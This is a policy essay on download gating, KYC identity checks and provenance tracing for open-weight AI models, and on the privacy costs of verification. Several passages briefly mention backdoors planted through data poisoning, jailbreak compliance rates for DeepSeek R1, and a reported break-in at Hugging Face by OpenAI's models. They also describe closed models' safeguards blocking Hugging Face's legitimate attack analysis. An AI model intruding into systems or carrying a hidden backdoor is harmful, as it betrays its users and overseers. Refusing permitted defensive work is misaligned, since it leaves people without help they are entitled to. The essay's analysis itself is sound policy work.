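*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Annotators checked 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which accounted for about half of all downloads, for gates. Gated models received about 3.6 percent of downloads in 2025. Models that only required users to accept conditions received 2.4 percent, and those that also asked them for information received 1.2 percent.

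These figures are shares of downloads, so they don't show what proportion of models have gates. Longpre and colleagues conclude that gating is increasing, and before 2023 there was practically none. But the share for models that only required users to accept conditions fell in 2025, from 3.3 percent in 2024, so the trend is not entirely clear.

The figures also omit some use of gated models, because people can get the same weights from somebody else's page. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress and repackage other developers' models. Three of them, including the community behind the desktop program LM Studio, received over 22 percent of recent downloads. Meta distributes Llama 3.2 behind a gate, but a quantized version was among the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Even a developer with a complete list of its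 own downloaders would have no record of the people who got that version.

### The second copy

In February 2023, Meta announced its first LLaMA large language model and offered the weights for noncommercial research to applicants it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights over BitTorrent. The files had presumably come from an approved applicant. Meta continued to vet applicants, but people could now get the weights without its approval.

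Today, copies of gated models are usually permitted by the license rather than leaked. Apache 2.0 lets anyone redistribute a model, so anyone may lawfully publish an ungated copy of a gated model under that license. In the discussion *Disable "gated access", it is Apache 2*, started by kno10, one user pointed this out to a developer and warned that ungated copies would distort the developer's download statistics. The user adamo1139 has already published an ungated copy of the previous version of Apertus, *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated*.

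Llama's license also permits redistribution, but with more conditions. After Meta refused him access to Llama 2, a user asked on Hugging Face's forum how to appeal. Someone suggested the ungated copies from Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, because "the content is basically the same". Another user on the forum was refused Llama 3.2 on Hugging Face, then downloaded it from Meta.

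Some people who republish a model keep its download gate. The developer of *apertus v1.5 8b text*, a version of the new Apertus without image and audio input, requires users to accept the same license and policy and approves them automatically. But Hugging Face gives users' contact details to whoever runs the page, so the Swiss team doesn't receive the names of people who download this version and can't email them when it releases new weights.

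Deleting the original has little effect on copies either. The company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, and volunteers uploaded a replacement. A version of the model ranked second on Longpre and colleagues' list of the most downloaded models created in the following year.

### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose that a laboratory gives its weights to a limited number of recipients and forbids them to share the files. If each recipient independently has a probability *p* of leaking them, the chance that none of *n* recipients does so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

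1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

One leak is enough, since the public can copy the files from then on.

| Chance that a given recipient leaks | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 63 percent | Over 99.99 percent | Practically 100 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent | Over 99.99 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent |

The values of *p* are only illustrations, because nobody seems to have measured how often recipients leak weights. The LLaMA case shows that leaks happen, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

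When *p* is small, the risk of a leak depends almost entirely on *n* multiplied by *p*. Vetting that makes each recipient ten times less likely to leak cuts the risk with 1,000 recipients from 63 percent to 10 percent. If the laboratory then admits ten times as many people because it trusts its vetting, the risk returns to 63 percent. To keep the risk at 10 percent with 10,000 recipients, each recipient's chance of leaking would have to be about one in 95,000. A passport check is unlikely to achieve this, because it doesn't test how well someone protects their computer.

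The formula also assumes that every recipient is equally risky, which is surely wrong. Suppose 999 of 1,000 applicants would never leak and one certainly would. The average risk is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of a leak is 100 percent instead of 63 percent. Vetting could remove the whole risk by finding that one person, but not by making the others more careful. Identity checks are therefore most useful if the danger comes from a few people whom a check would expose, such as someone using a false name or an employee of a sanctioned company. They help much less if leaks come from stolen passwords and badly configured servers, which can happen to anyone.

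It is also doubtful that leaks are independent. If recipients all keep the weights on the same cloud service, one break-in may expose many copies at once. For a given average risk, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one leak, because leaks tend to happen together. But the chance rises over time. If each recipient has a 0.1 percent risk per year and leaks are independent, 1,000 recipients have about a 99 percent chance of at least one leak within five years.

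A gate that eventually fails may still be worth having as part of a staged release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a staged release gives a developer time to improve its safeguards. A few months' delay could be enough for that, but it would do little against a danger that lasts as long as the file exists.

This applies only to weights that recipients have agreed not to share. When the license permits sharing, as Apache 2.0 does, recipients can pass on copies without breaking an agreement, so *p* is likely to be far higher than any value in the table.

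### Passing the duty along by license

A model's original developer could try to extend identity checks to later copies through its license. The license would allow redistribution only if each recipient verified the identity of the next one and bound them to do the same. The laboratory would check the medical-notes developer, who would check the hobbyist, who would check the clinic.

Licenses already pass on lighter duties in this way. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who redistributes a work to include the license and mark the files they have changed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a version of these terms for AI that requires anyone who shares a modified model to describe the change in its model card, the document that accompanies it. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), anyone who distributes Llama 4 or a derivative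 must include Meta's agreement and an attribution notice and display the words "Built with Llama". Derivatives' names must begin with "Llama".

Only the hobbyist and the clinic know whether the hobbyist looked at the clinic's papers before sending it a file, whereas anyone can see whether a model's name begins with "Llama". A laboratory could demand records of such checks, but only from hobbyists it knows about. If nine out of ten people carry out the check, the chance that all four transfers in a chain are checked is about 66 percent. Anyone who skips the check by posting the file publicly makes it available to everyone.

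The original developer is the obvious party to enforce such a license, and it could sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. A contract claim works against someone who accepted the terms, but is much harder to bring against a stranger who found the file on another site. A copyright claim can be brought against strangers too, and in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that a person who breaks the conditions of an open-source license may be infringing copyright. But it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, because a training process, not a person, produces the numbers.

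One contributor to *Apertus*, a thread on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, considers a user who accepts the Apertus use policy and then reposts the unmodified model under Apache 2.0. In the contributor's view, people who download the reposted copy have to follow only the license, although the person who reposted it may still be bound by the policy. That seems right as long as the policy is separate from the license. A developer who wanted an identity requirement to apply to reposted copies would have to write it into the license.

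Even clear terms have limited effect on someone who means to ignore them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite reports that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's license prohibited. They conclude that who can physically get the weights matters more than what the license forbids.

Hosting sites could enforce the duty by removing copies whose uploaders don't check who downloads them, but they would first have to recognize the copies. A government that made the duty law would have powers to investigate and fine people that a laboratory lacks, but it would have as much trouble as a laboratory in finding transfers between strangers.

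### Whether such a license would still count as open source in the EU

A developer could lose its exemption from some of the documentation duties in the EU's AI Act if its license requires later distributors to check users' identities. The exemption covers models released under a free and open-source license that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute them, as long as the weights and information about the architecture and use are public. The European Commission lets a provider verify its own users, but doesn't specify in its guidelines whether the provider may require all later distributors to do the same.

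The best argument that an open-source license may require anyone sharing a model to verify recipients comes from the Act's preamble, which accepts open-source licenses that require credit to the original provider and "identical or comparable terms of distribution". Some software licenses already oblige anyone who shares a modified program to share it on the same terms. A developer could argue that a duty to verify recipients is another term to be passed on with each copy, and that everyone remains free to distribute the model after checking recipients.

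A notice costs nothing to include, while a documentary check costs money for every recipient. A hobbyist who would have to inspect passports before sharing a quantized model will probably not share it, so a license requiring such checks would prevent most of the distribution it permits. The requirement would also fit badly with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, under which the rights in a program must extend to everyone who receives it without their having to execute a further license. The AI Act doesn't adopt that definition, but a court deciding what "free and open-source" means might well look at it.

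A license would probably keep the exemption if it only required distributors to show the terms and record a click, but probably not if it required documents at every step.

Some well-known licenses likely fall outside the exemption already. The Llama 4 license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, and the Commission's guidelines disqualify licenses with limits based on the number of users. *The Llama 4 Herd* also describes a term that denies people and companies based in the EU rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Even the Apertus policy might raise doubts. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative thread thought that requiring users to protect the two universities against claims arising from their use of the model could count as an extra restriction.

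The conflict mainly affects developers of smaller models, for which identity checks are hardest to justify. The exemption doesn't apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, so their developers would not lose it by adding such checks.

### Tracing a copy back to its source

Everyone who downloads a model from an ordinary gated page gets identical files, so if a copy turns up elsewhere, it could have come from any of the verified recipients. A list of their names would be more useful if the laboratory gave each recipient a slightly different copy and recorded who got which.

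Casper and colleagues review methods that might make this possible. One kind of watermark, or hidden identifying mark, slightly changes the model's choice of words as it generates text. Separate software makes these changes, and anyone who has the weights can turn it off. More durable watermarks are in the weights themselves. A developer can train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on a suspected copy. The developer can also add a faint pattern to the weights and look for it in a suspect file.

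Ordinary modifications can damage these marks. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which watermarks meant to identify a model's output became undetectable after fine-tuning, quantization, merging or pruning. Some patterns in the weights have resisted attempts to remove them, but distillation or several modifications in a row can still damage them. Researchers have no standard test of whether marks survive realistic sequences of modifications, such as quantizing a model and then fine-tuning it. If each recipient's copy is marked differently, two recipients may be able to blur both marks by averaging their files.

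Other methods compare models' weights and need no mark. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay fairly close to the original's, whereas two models trained separately from scratch have unrelated weights even if they share an architecture. Researchers can therefore test whether two models were trained independently, and some have reconstructed whole family trees of models. Simple rounding of the weights should leave enough resemblance to detect.

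Merged models are harder to trace. Casper and colleagues found that existing methods are mostly designed for models with a single parent, and can't reliably measure how much each of several models contributed. Comparing weights doesn't help identify where a distilled model came from, although one recent method that examines only a model's behavior may help. It is even harder to catch someone who disguises a model's origin.

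Scale is another obstacle. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping their ancestry with current methods would require comparing millions of pairs. If a laboratory tested 2 million models for descent from its own, and the test wrongly flagged one unrelated model in a thousand, it would falsely accuse the developers of about 2,000 models. The laboratory would need a second, more careful test before asking anyone to remove a file.

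Few developers appear to use provenance methods. Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025, though the developers may have used them without reporting it.

A third approach is cryptographic proof of training, in which a developer proves that it trained a model in a certain way, such as without a particular kind of data. This could help a hospital trust a model from a small supplier. However, generating the proofs currently takes too much computing power for models with billions of parameters. The proofs also would not identify anyone who downloaded the model.

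Ancestry tests can show that a file descends from Llama, but not who uploaded it or who has a copy. A watermark unique to each recipient's copy can show whose copy leaked, if the watermark survives, but that recipient may have been hacked.

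## Placing the duty on hosting sites and cloud companies

A developer that publishes a model loses track of it, but many later recipients download it from a hosting site. If the model is too big for their own machines, they also rent computers from a cloud company to run it. Some proposals would therefore make hosting sites and cloud companies responsible for know-your-customer checks.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes its weights, but only at chokepoints that people can't easily go around. Weights are a poor chokepoint because anyone can copy them and US export rules don't cover published files. Advanced chips are a better one because they are physical goods in limited supply and the rules already cover them. Hosting sites fall somewhere in between because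 they are convenient but not essential.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, apply similar reasoning to identity checks. They wrote the framework in November for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese laboratory that makes the GLM models. An earlier companion framework dealt with moderately risky models through identity checks, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people use the model. All three measures require the developer to control the connection between the user and the model. Once the weights are public, Tse and colleagues write, identity checks and monitoring "shift outward to distribution platforms and downstream deployers", which are the main remaining points of control.

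Their account of who might misuse a model supports this. Ordinary users rely on tools that others have made, skilled developers can fine-tune on one server, and professional teams and well-funded groups can do much more. But an ordinary user doesn't need a professional's skills if a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result. The team may publish it on a hosting site, where the user can download it. The largest models also take substantial computing power to run or fine-tune, which many users would have to rent.

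The framework has only a sentence or two on KYC and doesn't specify whose identity a site should check. Tse and colleagues also concede that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in placing the duty on someone else. Under the framework, however, developers should also test the worst that a modified version could do and postpone releases that are too dangerous. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026), which criticizes export controls, likewise argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

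### Four possible duties

A law could require at least four things of these companies. The table shows how each would apply to the earlier chain of a laboratory, a medical-notes developer, a hobbyist, a hosting site and a clinic.

| Duty | What the company would learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identify uploaders | The names of the laboratory, the developer and the hobbyist | The clinic, and anyone who changes a model without publishing it |
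| Identify downloaders | The names of the developer, the hobbyist and the clinic | Anyone who gets a copy from one of them |
| Screen files | Whether any version contains known malicious code | Everyone's identity, and most flaws hidden in the weights |
| Identify people who rent computers | The developer's name, if it rented chips for fine-tuning | The hobbyist and the clinic, who use their own machines |

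Identifying uploaders would be the cheapest identity check for a hosting site, because uploaders already need accounts and are probably far fewer than downloaders. It would also discourage the professional team that strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, since few people would do that under an account tied to their passport. If the hobbyist's file contained malicious code, investigators would have a name to start from. But it would not identify recipients such as the clinic, which is what a KYC rule is normally supposed to do.

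Requiring hosting sites to identify downloaders is closest to what a bank does. It would also fix a weakness in developers' own access checks, because a rejected applicant who tried someone else's page on the site would face the same identity check there.

A hosting site would have to decide which files require an identity check. If it covered everything, a student would need to show identification to download a small spelling corrector. If it covered only very capable models and their derivatives, it would have to recognize a hobbyist's compressed version of one under a new name. Ancestry tests, which check whether one model was derived from another, would probably help with that file, but less with merged or distilled models. The name the site recorded also might not show who will use the model. If an IT contractor downloads it for a clinic, the site records the contractor's name.

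### Screening files and making hosts liable

Most calls to regulate hosting sites concern the safety of the files, not the identity of the people downloading them. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that by April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had found about 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. In July 2025 another firm, Pillar Security, disclosed a way to hide malicious instructions in a common type of model file, which then numbered about 1.5 million. Hugging Face declined to treat this as a security flaw.

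Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, suggests that the Commerce Department use its powers over technology supply chains to impose security requirements on hosting sites. The sites would have to document where models came from and automatically scan files for known signs of tampering. He also wants Congress to extend software liability law to the distribution of models. He considers it unclear how much responsibility a site should bear, but calls the present situation, in which nobody is responsible, untenable.

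The clinic would benefit most from such screening, because it is relying on a file from a hobbyist it has never heard of. But a scanner looking for malicious code won't find a backdoor trained into the model's weights, which is a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off. Fedasiuk cites research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in a model with 13 billion parameters.

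A site could also test whether each model answers dangerous requests. Fedasiuk proposes something like this for cloud companies, which could distribute a model only if it met minimum scores on standard safety tests. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1 with common tricks for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while comparable American models complied with 8 percent. A minimum score would exclude models like R1 from American clouds, but it would probably also exclude some models that researchers deliberately leave without safety training.

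Liability might lead sites to check identities even if no law required it. A site that could be sued over a harmful file would want to know who uploaded it, so it could recover its losses from that person. It would have less reason to identify downloaders, unless the law also made it liable for what they did with the model.

### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies offer open-weight models in two ways. In one, the company runs the model itself and sells the answers, so it has an account for each customer and can monitor their requests, much as the developer of a hosted model can. Many businesses use open-weight models this way. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and says it runs Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, according to a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese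 AI use* (2026). An identity check would work about as well for these customers as for customers of a closed model.

In the other arrangement, the cloud company rents out a machine and the customer installs the software. The company can find out who is paying, as the 2024 cloud proposal would have required for foreign customers, but it doesn't ordinarily look at what the customer runs on the machine. If the developer in the example rents chips to fine-tune the medical model, the cloud company learns the developer's name and how many hours the developer used. The company would have to ask about the purpose or inspect the work to learn more.

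A rule that applied only above a threshold of computing power would exempt most of this activity. At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The export rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 starts at roughly 760 such chips, almost a hundred times as many. The medical fine-tune also took eight chips, for about 30 hours, which would cost $720 at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. Any threshold low enough to cover such jobs would also cover many ordinary businesses, so it would be simpler to check everyone who rents an advanced chip.

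Training a leading model from scratch takes far more chips, and the controls seem to matter more there. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in Chinese releases, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, partly to the new limits on overseas data centers. Such limits may mean laboratories publish fewer powerful models later, but they do little to restrict people who run the models already available.

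One US rule ties customer checks to computing power. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export certain advanced chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. The conditions for a license include customer screening by the buyer and safeguards against unauthorized remote use of the chips. The rule governs who can use particular chips, but it doesn't require anyone to identify people who download a model, and it doesn't cover someone who runs one on hardware bought elsewhere.

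### What Washington and Beijing have considered

US officials have considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models but have not done so. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the White House considered an executive order in 2025 that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation stopped all of these plans.

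The plans returned in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House's voluntary testing framework left the treatment of Chinese models unresolved. In September, Lawfare reported that the administration was again weighing Entity List designations and an order on hosting liability. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that the administration had not put the laboratories on the list by mid-October.

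AsiaOne reported that by November 20 officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies but were discussing whether to require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. The same day, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report with the House select committee on China that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track, and the report grouped some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

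These plans concern where a model comes from, and none of them, as reported, would make a site check who downloads it. The 2025 order would still probably have led most companies to stop offering Chinese models, because a company can hardly guarantee the security of a model that may contain an undetectable backdoor. It is unclear whether "hosting" meant storing the files, running the model for customers, or both.

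Derivatives of Chinese models would complicate a disclosure rule too, because the rule would have to specify whether they still count as Chinese. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained", and the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. If the laboratory in the example were Chinese, the clinic might not know that it had anything to disclose, since the hobbyist uploaded the file under a new name.

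The Chinese government may also restrict open models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cited emerging reports in July that Beijing was considering export controls on new ones. He expects Beijing to become uneasy about companies publishing models that can hack and whose safeguards people can quickly remove. Z.AI has already been more cautious with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, it first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

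Chinese controls could do more to limit the supply of open models than American rules for hosting sites, because many of the best open models are Chinese. The Chinese controls would not affect copies that people already have.

### How people could avoid the check

Someone who doesn't want to identify themselves to an American site can use a foreign one. Fedasiuk notes that people can download DeepSeek and Qwen from dozens of mirror sites, which hold copies of the same files. He expects the most sophisticated attackers to move to sites outside the reach of US law. He also worries that each new requirement would push ordinary developers toward Chinese-hosted sites with no screening.

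MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, is more optimistic. He proposes banning models that fail a safety review. He argues that a bad actor would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could reach all of these companies. He accepts that some people would still find banned models, as they do banned guns, but thinks ordinary companies would avoid them. For hosts outside the United States, he suggests cooperation with China, which already works with American police against scam centers and child pornography networks.

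MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary companies, but a bad actor doesn't have to use the services he names. His argument also works better for a ban than for an identity check. A ban can succeed by making a model hard to find and unattractive to most people, but an identity check is supposed to reveal who has the model. It would miss the people who switch to a foreign mirror, and the government would most want to know about them.

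Peer-to-peer sharing may not involve a hosting site. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download that in about 47 minutes. A law could require everyone who shares the file to check the next recipient, but it would be very hard to enforce.

A check on rented computers also misses anyone who owns a suitable machine. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so an ordinary laptop can run it. Organizations with their own servers can run much larger models, often for good reasons. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. According to Uren, Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2 on its own hardware,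 which also kept its sensitive data in-house.

Checking cloud customers could still delay misuse of models too large for most people's machines. According to Uren, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Models small enough for a laptop are presumably further behind. The delay therefore depends on how quickly small models catch up and how many people who want to cause harm can afford their own server.

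### California's age law and volunteer-run hosts

Some hosts lack the staff and user accounts that a company would have. A university department or a group of volunteers, for example, may keep copies of models on a server that anyone can use. A law that required every host to identify downloaders would force these groups to build an account system or shut down their servers.

California faced a similar problem with its Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), enacted in 2025. The act requires companies that provide operating systems to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup and pass an age range to apps. This is fairly simple for Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some of those versions have no central accounts. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that the act also appeared to make people who had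 contributed pieces of code responsible for complying.

After open-source organizations and developers objected, legislators revised the rules in a second bill, AB 1856. The bill limits the duties to complete consumer products, not the software components inside them. It also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a license that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater concludes that a law should match each party's duties to what that party knows and controls.

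This principle applies well to AI models. It supports exempting a volunteer who runs a small mirror, while allowing duties on a large commercial site that already has user accounts. It also supports giving a cloud company that runs a model for its customers different duties from one that only rents out machines.

California's exemption would work badly for a KYC rule, however, because it depends on the license. A site of any size could distribute any Apache 2.0 model, no matter how powerful, without checking anyone's identity, and lawyers would argue about whether the Llama license qualified. An age rule can still work with this gap because most children use mainstream devices, and few will install Linux to avoid a question about their age. But someone who wants a powerful model without showing identification would choose an exempt one.

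The age rule also requires much less. A user states an age and the system passes on only a range, while a KYC rule would require a name and some evidence for it. The 2025 act set a starting date of January 1, 2027, so California has not had time to show that its approach works.

An exemption based on the type of host would fit better. Slater points to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and sets lighter duties for certain organizations that support it. A KYC law could similarly exempt small noncommercial hosts, perhaps below a download limit. People avoiding the check could still use those hosts, and a popular host might exceed the limit within days of a major release. Without the exemption, volunteers would have to collect and protect strangers' identity documents.

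## What verification reveals about developers, and how it could reveal less

Anyone who checks identities before letting people download a model ends up with a file on everyone who passed. Volunteers who run a small host would have to protect that file, and developers would have to trust them to do it. Newer methods can confirm a single fact about someone, such as their age or nationality, without creating most of that file, but they make it harder to trace someone who later misuses the model.

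### What a check collects

The checks that AI companies run on users of their hosted models give a good idea of what such a file could contain. To pass the identity check in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a developer needs an original, physical government ID with a name, date of birth and photo, and may have to take a selfie. A business may have to supply its address, a tax or registration number, official documents and a description of how it wants to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI has also tightened its 2025 limit and now lets each person verify only one account or organization.

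The requirements in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* are similar. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the company's privacy policy for consumer accounts, which covers the image of the document, the details printed on it, a photo or video of the person, and "facial geometry templates", measurements that software uses to compare the selfie with the photo on the document. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the section on verification took effect on July 8, 2026 and doesn't apply to the developer platform, which has separate commercial terms.

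Anthropic hires a contractor, Persona Identities, to carry out the check. OpenAI uses the same contractor to vet individual security researchers, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026) lists what else the company may gather, depending on the method its client chooses. This includes previous names, marital status, utility bills, social media, IP address, device type, and records from credit bureaus and mobile phone companies. An AI company can add what it already has on the account, which at OpenAI includes payment details, transaction history and when people use its services, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026).

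Persona keeps the ID and selfie images on its own systems, and Anthropic can open them there when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Each client decides how long Persona keeps a document, and the periods vary widely. Persona holds face data for 14 days for Cash App, according to the payment service's *Biometric Privacy Policy*. Amazon, which also uses Persona, keeps such data for up to two years, according to its *About Facial Data*. Persona's founder has said his company's maximum is three years and OpenAI's policy is one year, Blaze News reported. Anthropic says it sets the period for its own users but gives no figure on its verification page.

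Persona will disclose face scans in response to a warrant or subpoena, and Anthropic says it shares verification data outside its contractors only when the law requires it. OpenAI's European policy, which covers personal data in general, is less restrictive. It lets the company share data with authorities, "industry peers" and others if it decides, in its sole discretion, that someone has broken its terms.

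### What thieves have taken

Companies that check identity documents have recently lost many of them in data breaches. IDScan.net, a Louisiana company, checks IDs for car rental firms, cannabis shops, gun stores and banks. Its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) reported that an intruder had access to part of the company's cloud storage from April 4 to September 2, 2026. The data may include names, contact details, birth dates, and driver's license and passport numbers.

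*IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that IDScan told the Illinois attorney general it believed 13 to 15 million people were affected. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the sellers claimed to have about 153 million scans. The sellers had reason to exaggerate, and some people may appear more than once in the data. But IDScan had not seen all the stolen data, so its estimate could be too low.

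In September, Krebs exposed sellers of licenses who had used his own Virginia license as a free sample. On November 23, six members of Congress wrote to IDScan, Persona and three other verification companies. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) quotes their advice that the companies limit how much personal information they collect, keep and share.

Discord, a chat service, had an earlier breach through its appeals process. Its customer support contractor, 5CA, reviewed complaints from users whose age Discord had judged wrongly. An intruder got into 5CA's systems, and about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). A company can delete documents promptly after an automated check and still accumulate them through appeals, because a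 person reviewing a disputed result needs to see evidence.

Deleting documents sooner helps, but less if an intruder stays for months. Suppose a company checks *n* people a day and keeps each document for *T* days. An intruder who has access for *D* days can copy the documents already there and those that arrive later, which makes

*n* × (*T* + *D*).

Suppose a company checks 1,000 documents a day and an intruder stays in its systems for 151 days, as IDScan's did. If the company keeps documents for three years, it would lose about 1.25 million of them. If it keeps them for 14 days, it would lose 165,000. Even if it deletes each document within seconds, it could lose 151,000 if the intruder can read them as they come in.

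People whose documents leak may also find it hard to get compensation. Under Persona's terms, US residents give up the right to join a class action against it, so each would have to bring a claim alone.

### Anonymity, pseudonymity and confidentiality

A person is anonymous if nobody can trace their actions to them, and pseudonymous if they act under a consistent name that others can't connect to their legal identity. Confidentiality means somebody knows who the person is and has promised not to tell.

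The hobbyist who uploads a compressed medical model under a username is pseudonymous, and the clinic that downloads it without signing in is close to anonymous, although the site may have logged its IP address. A KYC rule would leave both with only confidentiality, which would end if the record-keeper broke its promise, had its records stolen or received a court order to disclose them.

The 2024 cloud proposal would have made providers record login times and IP addresses. These records can show which city a developer was in on a given day, and sometimes which employer's network they were using.

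A download record that includes a name also shows what interested that person. Someone who downloads a model fine-tuned to discuss addiction or write erotica reveals something about themselves. So does someone who downloads a model with its safety training removed, though they may be a researcher testing how dangerous it is. The record shows only that they obtained the file, but an investigator or employer may read much more into it. The members of Congress who wrote to the verification companies also worried that adversarial foreign governments can infer Americans' behavior from "commercial data linked to government credentials" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*).

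US courts have faced a similar question about the privacy of book purchases. In *Tattered Cover v. City of Thornton* (2002), police had found a methamphetamine laboratory, two manuals on making drugs, and an empty envelope from a Denver bookstore. They wanted the store's records to learn who had ordered the manuals. The Colorado Supreme Court refused to allow the search, holding that the state constitution required police to show a compelling need for the customer's purchase record at a hearing where the store could object. A list of people who downloaded a chemistry model is much like that record, but a court elsewhere might well treat it as ordinary business data.

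Some evidence suggests that people read less freely when they think someone is watching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Nobody appears to have measured whether identity checks have a similar effect on model downloads. The effect could be smaller, since downloading a model differs from reading an encyclopedia and a private company's register is less alarming than a spy agency.

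### When the hobbyist has to collect passports

If the law required everyone who passes on a model to check the recipients, the hobbyist would have to collect other people's documents. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she would be responsible for them as the controller, the person who decides why and how personal data is used. She could avoid storing passports on her laptop by hiring a contractor such as Persona, but she would still be the controller. The contractor would be a processor, which follows the controller's instructions.

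The GDPR can apply to her even if she lives outside the EU and charges nothing, as long as she offers the model to people there. The regulation exempts purely personal activities, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that this exemption doesn't cover publishing personal data online for anyone to see. A public download page with a register of visitors seems unlikely to qualify as personal either.

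She would need a lawful basis for asking. Consent is a weak one, because it has to be freely given, and someone who must hand over a passport to get the model has little choice. Contract is weak too, because supplying a file doesn't normally require seeing a passport. A legal duty would be enough, but only if it came from EU or national law in Europe, so an American KYC statute would not help her with a visitor from Lyon.

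That leaves legitimate interests, which would require the hobbyist to show that she had a genuine reason for the check, couldn't achieve the same thing with less data, and had a reason that the visitor's rights didn't outweigh. OpenAI relies on this basis to prevent misuse when no specific law requires it to act. The argument is plausible for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but not for a spelling corrector. Face templates need a further justification, usually explicit consent, because the GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people.

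Minimization, another GDPR principle, limits a controller to the data it needs for its purpose. If the purpose is to keep a model out of an embargoed country, a home address may be relevant but a date of birth probably isn't. The principle also limits how long a controller can keep data, so a controller that keeps a passport image after the check is over has to explain why it still needs it.

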